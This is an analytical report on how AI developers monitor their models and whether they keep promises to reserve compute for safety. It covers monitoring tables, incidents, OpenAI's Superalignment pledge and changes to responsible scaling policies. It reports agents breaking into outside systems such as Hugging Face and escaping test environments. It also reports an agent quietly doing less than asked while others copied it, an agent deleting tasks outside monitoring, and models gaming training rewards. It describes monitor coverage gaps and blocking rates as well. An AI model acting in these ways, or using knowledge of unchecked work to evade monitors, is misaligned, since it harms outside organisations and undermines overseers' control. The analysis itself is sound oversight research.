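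The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry that summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

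The FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers, so a company that advertises monitoring it does not carry out risks FTC action. That authority applies less clearly when an agent breaks into a business that never bought anything from its developer. Such a business can sue, but Hugging Face first asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute and the complete records of the agents' actions. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Legal pressure also doesn't account for damage that nobody can trace, or that exceeds what the company could pay. It may even discourage some monitoring, because investigators can demand a monitor's records.

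Their planned share sales gave both companies another reason to avoid scandal. Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its initial share price. But investors mainly want to know about threats to their money. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that, in the prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

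### Pressure from staff

AI companies depend on researchers who could easily work elsewhere, many of whom worry about catastrophic risks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams had recently left. Axios does not give their reasons, so Freedman's view is an informed guess. At Anthropic, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

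Staff pressure is valuable because it can push a company to monitor for harm to outsiders, including disasters that have not happened yet. It is unlikely to help as much with harms that interest researchers less, such as fraud or fake intimate images. It also weakens easily, because the most worried employees lose their influence inside the company if they resign, and those who stay may own shares that are worth more if the next model is released on time.

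### Acting before or after an incident

Companies sometimes spend time and money on safeguards before anything has gone badly wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after finding that it had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

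Most of this early work also protected Anthropic itself. A model that learns to cheat is a worse product, and an intruder could steal the weights of a model that was expensive to train. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong, much of the harm fell on other organisations, and both companies extended monitoring to such tests only after their agents had broken into real systems. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if companies that aren't required to monitor act sooner to prevent their own losses than to prevent losses to others.

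OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and it responded with "significantly more" compute for monitoring. Increasing monitoring after a failure works if the first failure is as limited as this one, but it would be too late if the first failure were a biological attack.

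## Which companies monitor their models, and how much

Anthropic and OpenAI check customers' requests for signs of dangerous misuse and now monitor much of what their own agents do. In 2026, each disclosed serious gaps in its monitoring. Monitoring varies more among other large developers, and those that let anyone download a model can't monitor the copies that other people run.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI cover

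The table shows the monitoring that the two companies had described by late 2026. "Live" monitoring runs while the model works and can stop it, whereas a later review can only find what has already happened.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; other harms such as spam and images of child abuse | Mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks |
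| Misbehaviour by agents | Escapes from test environments, unexpected internet access, other unauthorised actions | Unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions, attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Customer traffic | Live classifiers on requests and answers | Live checks, which can stop an Astra agent mid-task |
| Internal agents | Live checks on the most autonomous agents, later review of most other use | Live monitoring whenever Astra uses tools; separate monitoring of coding agents and long sessions |
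| Training runs | Live classifier in higher-risk environments | All reinforcement learning with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tests of new models | Live classifier in internal cybersecurity tests | All tests with tools, for the same models |
| Published compute figure | Customer classifiers: close to 5% of inference costs for some models. Internal agents: none found | Internal monitoring: about 20% of the inference it covers. Customer traffic: none found |
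| What binds the company | Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change | Its Preparedness Framework, which it can change |

The compute figures don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI devotes more compute to monitoring, because Anthropic's figure covers monitoring of customer use and OpenAI's covers monitoring of internal work. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety doesn't allow a comparison either, because it excludes the classifiers.

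### Customer traffic since 2025

Anthropic has run classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to need them under its own policy, though it had not established that it was.

Anthropic also looks for less catastrophic harms. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at the same time, each covering a specific kind of harm. If a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, the company's software can add instructions to the prompt that change how Claude responds, instead of blocking the conversation. For images of child sexual abuse, the company compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with databases of known images. This should take far less compute than having a model examine every image, but it can't recognise an image that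 isn't in the databases.

OpenAI also added a monitor for biological and chemical risks to its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" biological capability. A fast classifier picked out ChatGPT agent conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it, so OpenAI could not release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards.

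Anthropic normally releases its models with classifiers that block activities such as developing malware. But it reduces these safeguards for organisations that test its models' hacking skills and for some early-access partners, who use the models to defend computer systems. Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, ran without these classifiers.

These exceptions exist for good reasons. A tester can't measure what a model can do if a classifier keeps interrupting it, and a defender may need to write the same code as an attacker. But the tests can cause harm. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, ran one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing the usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the models acted against real targets on the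 internet in ten of these runs.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to end any run that goes beyond the agreed task. This moves some of the monitoring, and presumably its compute cost, from the developer to the tester. A government institute can probably afford that, but the cost could burden a small research group that runs a test thousands of times.

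### Eleven months without a classifier

A company's description of its monitoring can be wrong even when the company believes it. The clearest example is the contractor chats that Anthropic left unprotected from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog yage.ai, says that Anthropic used these chats, 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people, to collect feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off the blocking of dangerous content. It also stopped the classifier from recording what it would have flagged, so reviewers had no unusual results to investigate.

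After discovering the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. Staff then examined 62 that it had marked as high-risk and that did not come from authorised attack tests, and found none in which a model had given an attacker usable help. This suggests that the failure did little damage, although the search could have missed something. Contractors working for Anthropic were also probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon.

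Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the classifier was still off, but its assessment did not include the contractor system, so readers could not have known about the gap. As far as anyone has reported, the gap was not an attempt to save compute. Anthropic had already developed the classifier and could have detected the fault with little compute, for example by regularly sending the system a harmless test message that should trigger an alert.

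### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed several ways it monitors its own agents: automatic review of how staff use its coding agent, Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes, and separate security monitoring. The review of Claude Code happened offline, meaning after the agent had acted.

According to the August 2026 risk report, about 30,000 agents work simultaneously on the company's main internal platform for agents. Automated checks had covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. About 50 priority cases a week go to human reviewers.

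If each decision were one command and an agent issued 300 commands a day, the checks would block that agent about once every five months. Engineers would hardly notice such a monitor, which makes it easier for the company to keep. Staffing also looks manageable, since 50 priority cases would occupy two or three full-time employees if each case took two hours to investigate.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well, that the checks miss bad behaviour, or that Anthropic has set a high threshold for blocking. To tell these apart, the company would need to find out how many harmful actions the checks miss, for example by testing the checks on actions already known to be harmful. The figures also can't show how much compute the checks use, because a billion quick scores from a probe might take less compute than a million reviews by a large language model.

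Some problems involve no forbidden action. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents worked on safety research and shared a notebook. One agent had doubts about the task, stopped looking for new methods and recorded this decision in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The automatic scores still looked normal, and three days passed before a person noticed the slow progress and read the notebook. Nobody had trained a monitor to look for agents that quietly did less than they were asked.

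Coverage was incomplete as well. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* mentions an agent that deleted many tasks while working outside the offline monitoring. Anthropic could not establish why, because the records it needed did not exist. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, but a similar case could still happen in the uses that remain uncovered.

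### OpenAI before and after August 2026

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It acknowledged on 18 August that its monitors "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". They did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Coverage under the new rule depends on a model's capability and the kind of work it does. A model between Sol and Astra could do some tasks that the rule doesn't cover, although OpenAI monitors its coding agents separately. Weaker models need less supervision, but the rule works only if OpenAI assigns each model to the right capability level before the model does anything harmful.

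OpenAI reviews whole sessions of its long-running agents because each step of a task can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something a user would never have approved.

In testing, OpenAI's new safeguards missed some failures, which the company rated as minor. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and did nothing. This failure seems minor partly because the command happened to time out, so an outside reviewer might have rated it as more serious.

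The methods OpenAI listed in October for testing its monitors include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses. The audits are especially useful because they can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, presents monitoring as evidence about how models behave as well as a way to stop them. The company observes models during training and internal use because a fixed set of tests can't cover everything that happens there.

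### Training environments at Anthropic

Anthropic also checks its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. A badly designed environment can reward cheating, and a model that learns to cheat may later break rules outside training. By spring 2026, teams were creating environments faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide what to do with each. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

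In this case, more monitoring compute could have produced more warnings for the same overworked reviewers. Reducing false alarms or hiring more reviewers might have helped more. A rule that counted only compute would credit a company for extra warnings even if nobody had time to read them.

After the July incidents, Anthropic added a live classifier to its internal cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

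The company also searched records of recent internal tests. In the tests that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration errors, but none of these led to a breach of systems outside the test environment.

### What stops a company from monitoring less

Both companies' main commitments are policies they wrote themselves. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process makes it harder for one product team to drop a safeguard, but the people who can reject the advice are also responsible for the company's revenue.

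Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it could no longer control a model. Its reasoning, which Axios quotes, was about what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. A company could use the same argument to drop a costly monitor that its competitors do not have.

Most large Western developers have similar policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include safeguards for released models, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight, but not a minimum amount of monitoring compute. A company could replace a large classifier with a small one, or check fewer sessions, and still follow such a policy if it judged the remaining safeguards sufficient.

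Law adds some pressure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet requirements there and in the European Union. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate, partly because some of its practices go beyond the law. Those practices are the easiest to abandon because no law requires them.

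### Google, Amazon, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's activation probes check for requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method Google tested. The probes do not check for misbehaviour by the model itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) suggests automatic checks on a model's written reasoning as a possible defence against such misbehaviour.

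Amazon filters both the requests to its Nova models and their answers. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. In 2025, xAI, which makes Grok, described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also publishes Llama Guard, a classifier that other companies can run alongside its downloadable Llama models.

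*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how DeepSeek monitors its own service. The service first compares each request with a list of risky keywords, then sends conversations that match to a language model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. The first stage takes very little compute, but it can easily miss a dangerous request that uses ordinary words. DeepSeek's researchers recommend that anyone else who runs the model add a similar system.

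Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers, in 2025. One version classifies a complete conversation, and another scores an answer as the model writes it. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has to follow the same Chinese rules for public AI services as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since 2023 these rules have required providers to stop illegal output when they find it, act against users who break the law, and report problems to the authorities.

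| Company | Main dangers covered | Monitoring described | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | Probes on customer traffic | Its own framework |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Filters on requests and answers | Its own framework |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Filters on requests | Its own framework |
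| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | A classifier for others to run | Its own framework |
| DeepSeek | Illegal and harmful content | Keyword filter, then a language model, on its own service | Chinese rules for public services |
| Alibaba | Illegal and harmful content | Classifiers for others to run | Chinese rules for public services |
| Moonshot | Illegal content | Duty to stop illegal output on public services | Chinese rules for public services |

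Most of these descriptions date from 2025, so the companies may now monitor more. The table also doesn't measure how well the systems work. For example, Chinese rules on illegal content cover banned political speech, so a company could use a lot of compute to check conversations and still detect few attempts to make a weapon.

### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released models that people can download and run themselves. When someone runs a copy, the questions and answers stay on hardware they own or rent, so the developer receives nothing to check. The developer can supply a classifier with the model, but users can leave it out. They can also retrain their copy to refuse less, and the developer can't recall it.

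Whoever runs the copy could monitor it instead. The largest models need several expensive chips, so many users rent access from a hosting company. The host processes every request and can access the model's internal activity, so it could use both classifiers and probes. A business that builds an app on a hosted model has its customers' conversations but usually not the internal activity, so it can usually check only text. When someone runs a model on their own computer, nobody else can monitor them.

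In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, hosting companies, users, and businesses that offer AI to the public to secure the systems they control. This would cover many copies of models that the original developer can't reach. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because duties on hosts would raise the cost of running its competitors' downloadable models.

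Hosts may be under even more pressure than developers to avoid the cost of monitoring. Suppose two companies host the same model and charge $1.00 per million tokens, of which 3 cents is profit. A classifier that added 5 percent to one company's inference costs would add nearly 5 cents and turn its profit into a loss. A probe that added only 1 percent would leave a profit of about 2 cents. If the company raised its price to cover the classifier, customers could get the same model from its competitor for less. Anthropic's customers can't do this, since nobody offers Claude without Anthropic's agreement.

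Developers could make monitoring easier by publishing a probe with each downloadable model. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam already works with software that many hosts use. Attackers could study a published probe, and retraining the model could make it less accurate, but it would still be better than no monitoring on services whose operators were willing to use it.

Monitoring at one company can also affect the danger from another company's models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which downloadable models regained more of their harmful abilities when researchers trained them with help from more powerful models. Companies that sell access to the strongest models therefore need to consider how customers may use the answers elsewhere, which is much harder to detect than a direct request for a weapon.

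### Outside tests and ratings

The best evidence about safeguards comes from people who try to defeat them, such as the specialists at the AI Security Institute. They attack models with the safeguards switched on and measure how much effort it takes to get harmful answers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that they found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, but that finding them was getting harder in some areas. For biological misuse, it took about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

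That roughly fortyfold increase suggests that companies can improve their safeguards quickly when they choose to. But it compares only two models, and having to do seven hours of expert work would not stop a determined group. Protection also varied between companies and between kinds of harmful request, so strong defences against biological weapons are little evidence of strong defences against fraud.

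Testers can achieve more when a company cooperates. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the two bodies materially improved the security of its systems. An outsider who uses only the public service can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a classifier. A tester with access to both can switch the classifier off and measure the difference.

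The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a different method for its *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts grade companies using public information and responses to a voluntary survey, both collected by the institute. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. That edition covered eight companies but did not include Amazon or Moonshot.

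These grades are a poor guide to monitoring, since a company can gain or lose marks for its policy on whistleblowers or its plans for very advanced AI. The method also favours companies that publish a lot, so two companies with identical monitors could get different grades if only one described its system. This makes sense if the aim is to encourage openness, but the index doesn't measure how many attacks each company would stop.

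Neither method reveals much about internal agents, whose work outsiders never see. OpenAI began to address this in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its safeguards and monitoring from a secure space on its premises. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. How useful the assessments are will depend on what the assessors can inspect and whether they can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes.

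### No monitoring or no information

We know that OpenAI's monitoring had a gap before August 2026 because the company disclosed it. A company that has published nothing about its internal agents may have no monitors, or may have good ones that it keeps secret. Treating a disclosed gap and silence alike as failures to monitor would be unfair and would discourage honesty. Nearly all the gaps described here are public because Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed them.

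Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, makes a similar point about Anthropic's August disclosures. He found some of them alarming but came away slightly more positive about the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

Companies can have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their monitoring secret. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's article *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one commenter worried about publishing the exact rate at which a company checks its models' outputs. A person or an AI agent that knew which work went unchecked could exploit that. In a separate comment, a reader asked for a clearer account of which kinds of misbehaviour were common, which were rare but severe, and which OpenAI had never seen. A company could publish that information without revealing the gaps in its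 monitoring.

A company's failure to publish details of its monitoring is therefore only weak evidence of neglect, but it isn't evidence of good monitoring either. The Hugging Face breach and the contractor chats both involved monitoring gaps at companies with unusually large safety teams, and outsiders learned of each gap only after the company had found it. Companies that have published less may well have similar gaps, and some may not yet know about them.

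## What became of promises to reserve compute for safety

The best-known promise to reserve compute for safety is the one OpenAI made in July 2023. More than three years later, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping it. Other promises are about safeguards rather than compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of these depend on what their rivals do.

### Twenty percent for superintelligence

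OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the system's work.

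The announcement first promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

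Taken literally, "secured to date" limits the pledge to compute OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips ordered but not yet received. Many people took it to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would ever have. The schedule for providing the compute was unclear even inside OpenAI. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

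Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its capacity then grew to 215 units in the second year, 464 in the third and 1,000 in the fourth.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20 units (20% of that year's compute) | 200 units (20%) | 356 units |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 units (2%) | 80 units |
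| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 units (5%) | 5 units (0.5%) | 20 units |
| 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 2 units (2%) | 14 units (1.4%) | 20 units |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, safety would get about 18 times as much compute as under the least generous ones. If OpenAI could leave most of the allocation to the last year, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the pledge.

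It was also unclear which teams would get the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The most natural reading is that the compute was for work by any team on controlling superintelligence, and that ordinary product safety did not count toward the promise.

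### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budgets. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

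The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Without him, the team had no one influential enough to win arguments about its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

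Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people on any research team may feel they deserve more chips. But the sources agreed that the allocation was far below 20 percent, and Leike described the shortage under his own name. Their account also explains how a company can miss such a target without deciding to abandon it. If managers divide up compute every quarter without first setting aside the promised share, a long-term project must compete each time with products and training runs that will produce results sooner.

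### OpenAI's answer

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a response and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. By Kahn's account, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. A company can reasonably change its mind about which research is most useful. Such a change would also explain why a team working on future systems might get less compute, but it doesn't show that the promised amount went to other safety work.

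Five U.S. senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge, what steps it was taking and, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied nine days later. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one particular team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had allocated so far.

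Altman described the pledge even more broadly in a post reproduced by NDTV, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He did not repeat that the percentage applied only to compute secured by July 2023, so a reader could easily think he was promising a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI is right that the original announcement did not reserve all the compute for one team. But the announcement did reserve it for superintelligence alignment, whereas "safety efforts" could include filters for ChatGPT. Counting those would make the pledge far easier to keep. If OpenAI's compute has grown tenfold since 2023, a fifth of the original amount is now 2 percent of the total. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research alone took about 4 percent of its compute, so a company with a similar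 programme could keep the pledge without reserving anything extra.

There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the compute that its members and many outsiders thought OpenAI had promised. The evidence does not show that OpenAI has broken the literal pledge, because the company has not said which compute counts toward it.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

A company can also promise a safeguard on the condition that its competitors have one too. OpenAI added such a condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

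The framework limits this. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then change its safeguards for that type of danger only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

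OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes some sense for misuse. In the earlier example, a monitor costing $100 million a year prevented $500 million of expected harm. If four fifths of the attackers it would have stopped could do the same damage with a rival's model, the monitor would prevent only $100 million of harm, which equals its cost.

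The argument is much weaker for monitoring a company's own agents. A rival's failure to supervise its agents doesn't reduce the damage OpenAI's agents could do by breaking into someone's servers. But OpenAI's exception covers all the safeguards required for a type of danger, and for cyberattacks these include safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own.

Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the whole 2025 Preparedness Framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation.

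The limits prevent OpenAI from using the exception to be the first to drop a safeguard, or to lower its safeguards to the level of the rival it is responding to. But if the rival has no classifier, OpenAI could replace a good classifier with a poor one and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the change would increase overall risk.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under the framework, the company's safety advisers are to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The special conditions for lowering a requirement don't seem to apply to this routine judgment.

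### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 relied on if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

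Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The measures on the second list are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

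In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. The company had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

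Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than defining it so that it requires little, though the public loses the protection in both cases.

One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. If the policy did always allow this, the original promise was weaker than it looked, which is a reason to read the current one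 closely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes promises to delay development in some circumstances. The first two promises below cover only models powerful enough to replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
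| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

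The last situation is the one in which competition would put the most pressure on a company to cut monitoring.

The OpenAI and Anthropic policies also treat doubt about competitors differently. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a competitor lacks them. Anthropic must delay only when it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. It may often lack that evidence, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic says that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgment.

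One of Anthropic's promises matters more for monitoring and does not depend on competitors. It says it will keep classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This promise sets a minimum for robustness but not for compute, so Anthropic can replace a classifier with one that uses a fortieth as much compute, as long as the new one is equally hard to get past.

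Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". A promise to match its rivals can make a company the best of them, but not safe enough if they are all careless.

Anthropic has still held models back since dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing in this case, but a pause in general release need not stop training or internal use, and a company that pauses voluntarily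 can decide for itself when to resume.

### What a testable promise needs

Outsiders can check whether a company is keeping a promise to reserve compute for safety only if they know what total the percentage refers to, when the company will provide the compute, and what work counts as safety work. They also need published figures and someone independent to verify them. The table shows how OpenAI could have written its 2023 pledge to meet these conditions.

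| | OpenAI's pledge | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Compute "secured to date" | All chips in operation on 5 July 2023, converted to H100 equivalents |
| Period | "Over the next four years" | At least 20% of that amount in every quarter until July 2027 |
| Recipient | "This effort", or the problem of superintelligence alignment | Research on controlling superintelligence, by any team, excluding product safety |
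| Published figures | None promised | Chip-hours used, reported every quarter |
| Outside check | None promised | An independent auditor compares the report with the company's records |

The testable version of the promise requires OpenAI to report the compute that teams use as well as the compute that managers allocate. Otherwise, a company could assign chips to a safety team on paper but lend them to another team whenever that team needed them. OpenAI should also report any requests for extra compute that it refused, to help show whether a team that used less than its share had run out of good experiments or had managers who wouldn't let it run them.

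A fixed total such as this one still shrinks as a share of a growing company's compute. A promise covering all future compute would avoid this, but it could force a company to give its safety researchers more compute than they could use well. Either kind of promise can be checked if the company states it clearly.

A company can identify even a small breach of its policy when the policy sets a precise number. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one round of model tests three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed. The company said that the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

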